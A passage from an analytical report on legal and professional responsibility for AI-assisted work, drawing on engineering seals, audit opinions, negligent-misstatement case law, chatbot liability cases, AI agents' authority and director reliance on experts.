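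Gillum argued that he could not be responsible for shop drawings by another company's employees, since he had no authority over them. The court rejected this argument because, under the statute of the time, an engineer who sealed any plan became responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, and Gillum had attached none. The firm also argued that engineers commonly left connections to fabricators, but the court found that this custom could not override the statute. It added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because their offence was disregarding their duty.

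An engineer could make Gillum's argument about an AI model with some force, because nobody can direct a model's reasoning as closely as a good supervisor directs a junior engineer. The court would probably give the same answer, since its decision depended on what Gillum had sealed and not on how much control he had.

The seal on the Hyatt drawings made a named person responsible for ensuring that somebody had done the calculation for the connection, and the board could remove that person from the profession for failing to do so. The seal did not make the connection stronger, and it may even have discouraged checking, because it gave the fabricator a reason to think that the engineers had finished their part.

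### An AI-drafted report and AI-drafted plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, had two jobs for one client. The first was a report on a chemical contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had observed for more than a year. The second was plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer was not a confident writer and had relied on a mentor to review drafts, but the mentor had just retired. The engineer used AI software for both jobs without telling the client.

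Engineer A entered the client's information into the software and refined the prompts to get a first draft of the report. The engineer then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched the web for copied phrases and reworded some passages. The report went to the client with a seal and a "draft" label. The client found it satisfactory apart from minor edits, but said it seemed to have two authors.

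Engineer A drafted the plans with a tool that was new to the market and gave them only a cursory review, adjusting a few things to fit the site. The client found dimensions that did not line up and safety features missing that local regulations required.

The board judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject, and the thorough check kept the report under the engineer's "direction and control". But the engineer was wrong to upload the client's confidential information without permission and to leave out technical citations. The board reasoned that putting information into an "open-source interface" was like placing it in the public domain. That is doubtful as a general rule, because confidentiality depends on where the data goes, and open-source software can run on the engineer's own computer without sending data anywhere.

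The board found that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the drafting tool and its output before sealing the plans. It did not object to using the tool. The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It compared the software to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints at the start, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it.

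The board concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it encouraged openness when AI plays a large part. But in its discussion the board argued that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that the duty to give credit for engineering work therefore warranted disclosure, so an engineer could cite the opinion in support of either answer.

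The finding on the report is also hard to reconcile with the society's rule on late review, since Engineer A, too, checked the draft only after it was complete. The best explanation is that the engineer was already familiar with the work before the review, having known the site, gathered the material and guided the software through several prompts. The depth of the check seems to have mattered more than who wrote the first draft.

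The board had reached similar conclusions about earlier technology. In Case 90-6, it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design systems, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. According to a later NSPE opinion, the society's current definition of responsible charge requires more than those older cases, which accepted plans by others if the engineer had checked them. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem." He then began offering design and construction services in a field where he had no experience. The board found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgement. Engineer A, by contrast, was competent to do the work but failed to apply that competence to the plans.

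### Reproduce the output or verify it?

Licensing boards have begun to turn these principles into instructions. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings together the US state boards, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. Under the statement, licensed professionals remain responsible for their decisions and must check AI outputs independently. NCEES also asks the state boards to write more specific rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that the statement was not part of the state's law or rules.

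North Carolina has a stricter test. Under the state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), an engineer who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". PEGNL, the regulator for engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, took another approach in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

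| | North Carolina, July 2025 | Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the output | The engineer must be able to reproduce it without AI | The engineer must verify it by traditional methods or professional judgement |
| Checking the tool | The engineer should understand its capabilities and limits | The engineer must test it on problems with known answers and look for cases where it fails |
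| Input data | Only data that a licensee has verified | Documented sources; for commercial language models, evidence about the vendor can stand in for the training data |
| Telling the client | No requirement | Required when AI materially influences the work |

According to the Canadian guideline, nobody can fully verify the inner workings of most tools built on large language models, so their outputs need more human review. The guideline also states that blaming the software will not be a defence for engineers in disciplinary proceedings.

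North Carolina's test has clear advantages. An engineer who can produce the same result without AI almost certainly understands it and can explain it to a building official or a court. The test would exclude the buyer of the highway CD-ROM, however carefully that person read the output. It also keeps engineers in practice, so they can still work when the software is unavailable or wrong. At the Hyatt, an independent calculation of one connection would have exposed the danger.

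Finding a design can be much harder than checking it. If each of the 40 bars in a roof truss could be any of 20 standard sizes, there are 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵², possible combinations. An AI might find an unusually light one that no engineer would have found in a lifetime. But checking the strength of its bars under ten loading conditions takes only 400 calculations, which ordinary structural software can do in seconds. If "reproducing the output" means arriving at the same truss, the engineer fails the test even though the truss may be safe. Reproducing a language model's design is harder still, because the same prompt can produce a different design each time.

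Engineers already seal designs that nobody could calculate by hand. They use conventional software to calculate the stresses in a complicated frame, then check parts of the result against simpler calculations. North Carolina's wording permits this because it excludes only AI programs. But the line between AI and conventional software is not always clear, and an older optimisation program might also produce a truss design that no person would think of.

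Defenders of the test can reply that a check covers only what the checker thinks of. The 400 calculations in the example cover the bars but not the joints between them, and a joint failed at the Hyatt. A person who derives a design has to decide about every joint, while a reviewer may not notice that one is missing. Engineers can count less on codes and checklists the more unusual a design is, because these were written for familiar designs.

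The test can still work if "output" means the demonstration that a design is safe. The engineer would then have to show without AI that the bars, joints and foundations can carry their loads, but would not have to repeat the AI's search. Under North Carolina's guideline, the engineer should also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, which fits this reading. But the literal wording is stricter, and an engineer who relied on the looser reading would be taking a risk.

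Predictions are a harder case because an engineer may be unable to reproduce them. If an AI estimates landslide risk from patterns in thousands of past slopes, an engineer could make a separate estimate without AI but might have no way to reproduce the AI's. Newfoundland and Labrador's guideline lists predictive AI for geotechnical risk as an appropriate use if the engineer documents its validation and interprets the result. This lets engineers use a helpful tool, but it requires them to trust the tool's record on other slopes. The guideline is also looser than North Carolina's, because verification by "professional judgment" could mean a week of calculations or a few minutes of reading.

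### When the seal itself is false

A seal is useful only if the person it names applied it. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* describes a significant increase in misuse, including in design work bought through the freelance platforms Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, somebody used the seals of three engineers, and investigators traced the culprit to Bangladesh. People often discover the fraud only when an owner or inspector tries to contact the engineer. The board recommends using digital signatures and routinely calling every professional named on a project.

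At the national level, NCEES (2026) has set up a working group on fraudulent seals, which its newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2026), calls a growing issue. For the council's annual meeting in August 2026, its licensure committee proposed new definitions of seals and signatures for the model law, a template that states can adopt. The definition in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describes a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". The board of directors endorsed the proposal. If the council approved it, another committee would work the wording into the model law, and each state would still have to change its own law. The licensure committee acknowledged that better definitions would not stop the fraud, and none of its ten motions dealt with AI.

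Its chair also raised the idea of replacing images of seals with a fully digital system like the ones banks use. The council's model rules already describe a good digital signature as one that is unique to the signer, is under that person's sole control, can be verified by others, and becomes invalid if anyone changes the document. Such a signature would defeat most of the forgeries in Maryland, but it would not have helped at the Hyatt, where the seal was genuine and nobody had done the calculation.

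### How an auditor's opinion differs

An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts is a different kind of certificate. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and an independent auditor examines them and reports to the shareholders. The engineers' society considers review after preparation insufficient for a seal, but an audit depends on it, because an auditor who had helped write the accounts would be checking their own work.

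The auditor therefore has to state what the opinion covers. Under the International Standards on Auditing, the report identifies the company, the financial statements audited, the date or period, and the accounting rules the managers had to follow. It also sets out the responsibilities of the managers and the auditor. The opinion does not cover whether the company is well run or whether its shares are a good investment.

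An audit report also states how sure the auditor is. An audit gives "reasonable assurance", which the standards describe as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. Auditors test samples of transactions and look for material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. A cheaper engagement called a review gives only "limited assurance". The accountant reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

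Standard wording lets readers notice when something is wrong. In a clean audit opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, or uses an equivalent phrase. If a material problem has limited effects, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which explains the problem and includes the words "except for". A banker used to reading clean opinions will notice those words immediately. If the accounts are misleading as a whole, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, and thinks the possible effects are both material and widespread, declines to give an opinion.

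An engineer's seal doesn't show how confident the engineer is. It looks the same on the drawings for a routine garage and for a daring footbridge. A chatbot can express degrees of confidence with phrases like "likely", "almost certainly" or "I'm confident", but these have no agreed meaning and no set amount of checking behind them.

The audit also suggests an option for engineers who examine AI-generated designs they did not help produce. They could certify a narrower claim instead of sealing the whole design. For example, an engineer could certify that the truss meets a named code under ten listed loading conditions and state that the certificate does not cover the joints. Missouri's statute already allows engineers to attach a sealed statement limiting their responsibility to particular documents or parts of them. A permit office would still need someone to take responsibility for the rest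 of the building.

### What certificates have in common

The seal and the audit opinion share six components, though the two professions handle them differently.

| Component | Engineer's seal | Auditor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory with a recognised status | A licensed engineer | A licensed auditor or audit firm |
| A fixed object | A final drawing or report; changes need a new seal | Named accounts for a stated date or period |
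| A defined claim | The engineer was in responsible charge and answers for the contents | The accounts are fair in all material respects under stated rules |
| Required work before signing | Involvement in the design, or direct supervision of it | Independent examination and testing |
| Recipients who act on it | Permit offices, builders and owners | Shareholders, and in practice lenders and regulators |
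| A penalty for signing wrongly | Discipline, up to loss of the licence | Discipline, up to loss of the right to audit |

A software company could give an AI output some features of a professional seal or certificate. It could lock the version of a report, add a digital signature, state which kinds of case the system has passed tests on, and use standard phrases for levels of confidence. The model would still have no licence to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on a person or a company.

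Penalties also require a body to impose them. In June 2026, the board that licenses engineers in Alaska came within days of closing after the governor vetoed a bill to extend its life. The legislature overrode the veto 45 to 15. Supporters had asked who would design the state's natural gas projects and be accountable for their safety if the board disappeared.

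## When may people rely on a statement, and who pays if it is wrong?

A licensing board can punish an engineer for sealing a bad drawing, but it does not compensate anyone who lost money because of the drawing. Clients can usually sue under their contract, and other people may have a claim for negligent misstatement, which US lawyers call negligent misrepresentation.

In a typical claim, someone carelessly makes a false statement for a particular purpose, knowing who will receive it. The recipient reasonably relies on it, by acting on it as true for that purpose, and loses money as a result. A surveyor who carelessly tells a house buyer that a bad roof is sound may have to pay for a new roof, but a neighbour who overhears the remark and buys the identical house next door has no claim.

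### Who can sue?

The classic argument against wide liability is Cardozo's judgment for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern, and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. After a junior accountant had totalled the ledger, a Stern employee added $706,843 of invented sales, and nobody at the accounting firm checked the entry. Ultramares, a lender that nobody had mentioned to the accountants, relied on one copy when it made loans to Stern. A jury awarded it $187,576.

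The court accepted that the audit was careless but set aside the award. Cardozo feared that a single slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. That buyer could sue because the purpose of the certificate was to inform the buyer, whereas Stern had ordered the audit mainly for its own use.

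Lenders whom the accountants did not know could still sue them for fraud, which Cardozo said includes "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". The court ordered a new trial on that claim because the accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. Someone who certifies an AI's output as fact without looking at it could also be accused of fraud.

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, recognised that a duty of care for a statement can exist without a contract. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client, Easipower, could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which gave a favourable reference free of charge. Easipower went into liquidation a few months later. The Lords held that a person who voluntarily accepts responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to whoever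 they know will rely on it. Heller did not need to know the agency's name, because it must have realised that the other bank was asking on behalf of a customer. But the agency recovered nothing, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility", and this disclaimer prevented the duty from arising.

The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of US law, took a middle position in section 552 of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. A person who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable to a "limited group of persons" whom they intend to guide, or know their client intends to guide. They are liable only for losses from the intended transaction or a substantially similar one. A bank can therefore sue an auditor who knew the client was seeking a bank loan, even if the auditor did not know which bank would lend. Someone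 who buys the client's shares after seeing the same accounts is outside the group.

In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), a company bought some shares in another company, took it over, and then blamed the target's auditors for misleading accounts. The House of Lords held that the auditors were not liable merely because they could easily have foreseen that investors would read the accounts. UK law required the audit to help shareholders exercise their rights in running the company, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. Outside bidders therefore had no claim, and neither did existing shareholders who bought more.

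Lord Oliver, one of the judges, said a duty typically exists when the adviser knows what the advice is for, that it will reach a particular person or an ascertainable class, and that they will probably act on it "without independent inquiry", and when they then do so and lose money. The adviser's knowledge can be inferred from the circumstances.

The UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018) shows how strictly courts apply the requirement of a known recipient. A gambler asked the Playboy Club in London to let him cash large cheques. To hide the reason for the inquiry, the club had an associated company, Burlington, ask his bank for a reference. The bank described him as trustworthy for up to £1.6 million a week, although he had no account there until two days later. His cheques for £1.25 million bounced, and the club lost £802,940.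 The club had no claim against the bank because the bank knew only about Burlington, which had lost nothing.

The following table applies the rules to three parties who might rely on a careless but honest audit.

| Who relied on the audit? | *Ultramares* | Section 552 | *Caparo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank that the auditor knew would use it for a particular loan | Only if informing the bank was the main point of the audit | Can sue | Can sue |
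| One of several unnamed banks that the auditor knew the client would approach for that loan | Cannot sue | Can sue | Can probably sue |
| A takeover bidder who read the published accounts | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |

These rules are hard to apply to a public chatbot. Its users are an enormous and changing group, which was Cardozo's worry. But the provider sends each answer directly to the person who asked, and that person may have typed in why they want it, such as to decide whether to sign a lease. The system then holds the information that Lord Oliver expected an adviser to have, though perhaps no employee has read it. Providers could owe duties to many users if courts treat a company as knowing whatever its software receives, but they will rarely owe one if courts require a human being to have known the user's purpose.

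### How much of the loss?

A successful claimant does not necessarily recover the whole loss. Lord Hoffmann illustrated this with a mountaineer who is worried about his knee. A doctor carelessly declares the knee fit, and the mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled. On the climb, he is injured in a way that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor does not have to pay for the injury, even though it would not have happened without the doctor's mistake.

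In *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), known as SAAMCO, the House of Lords applied this idea to valuers who had overvalued property for mortgage lenders. In all three appeals, the lender would not have lent if it had known the true value, and a falling market greatly increased its loss. Lord Hoffmann distinguished between giving someone information for a decision and advising them what to do. Someone who supplies information is responsible only for the consequences of the information being wrong, while an adviser has to consider the whole course of action and is responsible for all the foreseeable loss from taking it.

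For one of the lenders, valuers put the property at £3.5 million when it was worth £2.1 million, an overvaluation of £1.4 million, according to Estates Gazette's *Nykredit Mortgage Bank plc v Edward Erdman Group Ltd (No 2)*. *Valuers not liable for property market losses* (Magrath, 1996) reports that the trial judge awarded the bank its full loss of about £3.06 million. The House of Lords cut the award to £1.4 million. The bank would have lost the other £1.66 million or so even if the property had been worth £3.5 million, mostly because it had taken the risk of a falling market.

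In a typical case of this kind, then,

damages = the smaller of (loss on the loan) and (valuation − true value).

If Nykredit had lost only £1 million, it would have recovered all of it. Another of the three lenders kept its full award of £7.3 million because that amount did not exceed the overvaluation. If Nykredit's valuers had agreed to advise the bank on whether to make the loan, they could have owed its whole loss of £3.06 million.

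The rule can reduce damages to nothing. In the UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017), an investor lent £200,000 to a friend who wanted to redevelop a disused heating tower. The investor's solicitor carelessly left a statement in the loan documents that the money would help pay for the development. The friend meant to use it to buy the tower from his own company and clear its debts. The investor would not have lent the money if he had known this. But £200,000 was far too little to complete the development, so he would have lost his money even if the statement had been true. The solicitors therefore did not have to compensate him for the loss.

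Lawyers found it hard to sort real cases into "information" and "advice". In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), which reached the UK Supreme Court, auditors had wrongly told a small mortgage lender that it could use "hedge accounting". This method kept swings in the value of its interest rate swaps, which are contracts that protect against changes in borrowing costs, out of its accounts. When the auditors discovered their mistake, the lender was found to have too little capital to satisfy its regulator. It had to close the swaps early, at a cost of more than £32 million. The lower courts, following their reading of SAAMCO, had refused to make the auditors pay for this.

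The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The majority looked at the purpose of the advice, which was to establish whether the society could use hedge accounting to run its business within the capital rules. The loss came from the risk the advice was supposed to help the society assess, so the auditors were liable. The court halved the damages because the society had been overambitious in its use of swaps.

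*A watershed in negligence law* (Hargreaves, 2026) slightly overstates the change when it says the decision swept away the distinction between advice and information. The UK Supreme Court described cases as lying on a spectrum, a point it credited to its 2017 judgment. To cross-check the result, it kept Lord Hoffmann's question of what would have happened if the information had been right.

A company whose AI tool estimates property values for lenders is in a similar position to the valuers in SAAMCO. If the company also sells a tool for deciding which loans to make, that tool is meant to protect the lender from bad loans, so the company has a weaker argument for limiting damages to the error in the valuation. What the company undertook to provide matters more than the wording on the screen. The lender may be free to ignore the output of either tool.

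### Credit ratings as opinions and as rules

Agencies such as Standard & Poor's grade how likely borrowers are to repay. They have long described these ratings as opinions, and in the United States they have claimed the same constitutional protection as newspaper editorials. But regulators wrote the ratings into their rules. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and it later restricted money market funds to securities with high ratings. A downgrade could therefore oblige an investor to act without any order from the agency.

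The leading case on whether investors can sue over a rating is Australian. The bank ABN Amro created the Rembrandt notes, a complicated bet on companies' creditworthiness made with borrowed money, and S&P rated them AAA. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought notes between November 2006 and June 2007. Greenacre and O'Connor report in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency* that the notes fell to less than a tenth of their purchase value after the financial crisis began. Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans (2012) put the councils' losses at about A$30 million and describe the trial judgment as the first to hold a rating agency liable for a negligent AAA rating.

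Three appeal judges unanimously upheld that judgment in *ABN AMRO v Bathurst* (2014), as Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports. They found that S&P had misled the councils and breached a duty of care to them. Calling the rating an opinion did not protect S&P from liability. As Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* explains, S&P used the AAA grade to tell investors that it considered the notes' capacity to meet their obligations "extremely strong". S&P also implied that it had reasonable grounds for this view and had formed it with care and skill. Both representations were misleading.

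Ratings often carry a warning that they are not recommendations to buy. That may protect an agency from complaints that an investment was unsuitable, but the agency is still making a claim about creditworthiness. Cardozo's worry also applies less to this case, because only a limited number of people can buy a particular issue of notes and they cannot lose more than they invest. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that investors will find it much harder to establish a duty if they can assess the risk themselves or if the product is simple.

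*Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) links incorrect ratings of complex products to the collapse of the US subprime mortgage market and the 2008 crisis. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace references to ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Ratings lost much of their official force, though investors could still use them.

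The Act also repealed a rule that had shielded rating agencies from liability as experts when companies quoted their ratings in the formal documents for selling securities. The agencies were still willing to publish ratings for investors to use, but they refused to let companies quote the ratings because they would not accept an expert's liability. The SEC required issuers of some asset-backed securities to disclose ratings, so the refusal threatened to halt sales of those securities. SEC staff then allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

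### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, applied the law of negligent misstatement to a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced rate within days, but Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

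The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot because customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another, or to check one against the other. The airline also invoked its contract terms, but it had not given the tribunal a copy.

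Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36, by the tribunal's count, and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced rate, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 in damages. The two fares the tribunal lists add up to C$10 more than its total. Interest and fees brought the award to C$812.02. The tribunal did not mention SAAMCO, but Lord Hoffmann's test would give the same damages, since Moffatt lost C$650.88 because the information was wrong.

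The law academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, pointed out that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case does not show how much testing would count as reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defend a similar claim more successfully.

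A general-purpose chatbot also differs from an airline's because it does not speak for the business whose rules it describes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. The Georgia court based its decision partly on OpenAI's warnings that the system could produce false information. The journalist had seen such warnings, had access to the lawsuit, and soon established that the accusation was false. He had not relied on the output, so the case offers little guidance about a user who reads the same warning, cannot check the answer and loses money.

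Courts may also refuse to enforce a disclaimer that the reader has seen. In *Smith v Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer was paying for the report and would probably rely on it. The report disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable under UK legislation on unfair terms, because such buyers could not easily afford a second survey and valuing the house was not especially difficult. The advertising agency in *Hedley Byrne*, by contrast, was a business that had paid nothing for the information it received.

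A disclaimer under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would therefore protect a free general-purpose service better than it would protect an airline that sends customers to its chatbot to learn the airline's rules. The disclaimer may not make anyone check the answer, even where it does protect the company.

### Purchases and promises by AI agents

AI agents can now place orders and negotiate for their users. When a human agent does this, the agent binds the person they represent, called the principal, if they have actual authority, meaning the principal's permission. The agent can also bind the principal through apparent authority, which exists when the principal's words or actions lead the other party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission.

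Suppose a company tells a supplier to accept orders from its AI purchasing agent but limits the agent to $5,000 per order. If the agent orders $8,000 of paper, the supplier can probably hold the company to the order, because the company vouched for the agent without disclosing the limit. If the agent orders $8 million of paper for an office of 20 people, the supplier should suspect a mistake. If a user's agent emails a stranger and offers to buy a car, the agent's own assurance that it has permission does not bind the user.

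The doctrine does not fit AI perfectly, because an agent in law has to be a person. The American Law Institute's later summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court taking that view could still treat the $8,000 order as the company's own act, like an order that an employee mistyped. US federal law on electronic contracts accepts agreements that software makes if the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound, but it does not specify when it is.

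Courts will probably be less willing to enforce promises that no reasonable person would take seriously. In 2023, a customer told a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to everything he said, then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a new car. He had no good reason to believe that the dealer had authorised the sale. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a more serious claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise itself, and that its words did not express the provider's intention to make one. It also found the provider not liable for the false information, partly because the provider had warned users about errors.

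This is easier to justify for a general-purpose chatbot than for one that a shop has put in charge of refunds. A shop that invites customers to settle complaints with its chatbot gives them reason to think an ordinary refund offer is genuine.

A user's permission may not be enough for the business an AI agent deals with. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleges that the agent enters its site without its permission and without identifying itself. The dispute is about access, so a court could resolve it without deciding who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

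### Directors who rely on experts

In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected" under section 141(e) of the state's corporation law when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees or board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on reports from "any other person", if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

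The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, based largely on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk did not count as a report under section 141(e), because the chief executive was poorly informed about the deal. Directors can also lose the protection if they did not actually rely on the expert, or if they missed a problem so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said.

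The simplest argument against treating an AI system as an expert under this section is the wording, because software is not an officer, an employee or a person. Human experts also have licences and reputations to lose, and a company can often sue them for careless advice. A board can question them about their reasoning, which is harder with an opaque system.

The argument for protecting directors who rely on AI systems is that the section exists to let directors use better information than their own, and some systems may forecast demand or detect fraud better than any consultant. A board can select a system with reasonable care by testing it on the company's past decisions, which it can seldom do with a consultant. Refusing protection could push directors towards less accurate human advice because that advice is legally safer. These are good reasons for the legislature to amend the section,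 but weaker reasons to interpret the word "person" as including an AI system.

Companies can avoid most of the difficulty by having a finance officer or outside adviser use the system, check the result and present a report under their own name. The directors then rely on a person the section covers. Ferrario and colleagues similarly view the skilled user and the system together as the expert. But after *Van Gorkom*, an officer who reads out an AI's valuation without understanding it gives the board little protection.

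Directors who are not protected by section 141(e) are not automatically liable for a bad decision. Shareholders would generally still have to prove gross negligence or worse, and many Delaware companies' charters bar damages against directors for carelessness. The section protects directors only in relying on information or advice. Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing its management, so directors who approve every recommendation without considering it risk a finding that they never exercised their own judgment.

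## When does the law treat a recommendation as the decision?

A recommendation can settle a case even when someone else has the formal right to decide it. The law then has to determine whether the recommendation counts as the decision, because people can usually challenge a decision and demand reasons for it, but can seldom do either with advice. Courts and legislatures have developed tests that measure different things, so the same credit score can be advice under one test and a decision under another.

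### Advice that is dangerous to ignore

The leading American case, *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), was a dispute over reservoir levels. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, runs the reservoirs and canals of the Klamath Project in Oregon and California. In 1992 it told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered species of sucker, a freshwater fish. The Service replied with a "biological opinion", which concluded that the project was likely to jeopardise the fish and proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau agreed to comply. Two irrigation districts and two ranch operators, who expected to get less water, sued the Service.

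The government argued that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong agency, because the Bureau was free to decide what to do with the opinion. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In the judgment, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Scalia wrote that the opinion had an "advisory function" in theory but a "powerful coercive effect" in reality, and that the Service knew of its "virtually determinative effect". The opinion came with a statement that protected the Bureau from liability for harming the fish, as long as the Bureau met certain conditions. The Bureau could ignore the opinion, but its staff would then risk fines or even prison if the project killed protected fish.

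The Court used the phrase "virtually determinative effect" when discussing whether the ranchers could trace their loss to the Service, which they did not have to prove conclusively at that stage. It used a stricter test to decide whether the opinion was a final act that judges could review. Under that test, the agency must have finished deciding, and its act must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The opinion passed because it changed the Bureau's legal position. The Court contrasted it with the reports in two earlier cases, including a commission's list of military bases to close, which the President could reject without any legal consequence.

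Courts still use this test. In *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a finding that a peat company's land contained federally protected waters. The company could have ignored the finding and started digging, but it would have risked penalties of up to $37,500 a day. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2011), an appeals court let insecticide manufacturers challenge a biological opinion before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had acted on it.

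Under this test, the legal consequences of rejecting advice matter more than how often people reject it. Even if a president approved every list of base closures for 50 years, the lists would still be advice.

### Guidance that officials treat as binding

US agencies must usually consult the public before making a binding rule, but they can issue guidance without doing so. This gives them a reason to describe a rule as guidance. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has sometimes considered how officials use a document, not just what the agency calls it.

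In *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988), the EPA used a mathematical model of how pollutants spread through groundwater to decide which factories' waste should count as hazardous. The agency called the model a nonbinding policy, but the court held that it was a rule because the agency had in practice treated it as settling the questions it covered. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the court set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution, which ended with a standard notice that it was only guidance but which the agency's field staff treated as controlling.

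These cases focus on how an institution behaves, and a disclaimer carries little weight if officials disregard it. But the same court has not always put behaviour first. In 2014 it refused to review EPA guidance on coal mining permits, mainly because applicants and state officials were legally free to ignore the guidance. An AI vendor that labels its output "for information only" would do better under the 2014 approach than under *McLouth*.

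### The credit score that became a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks and other businesses scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a debt. Its software assumes that each person will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to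 interpret Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA could plausibly argue that the article did not apply to it, because its software only calculated a number and the bank decided whether to lend.

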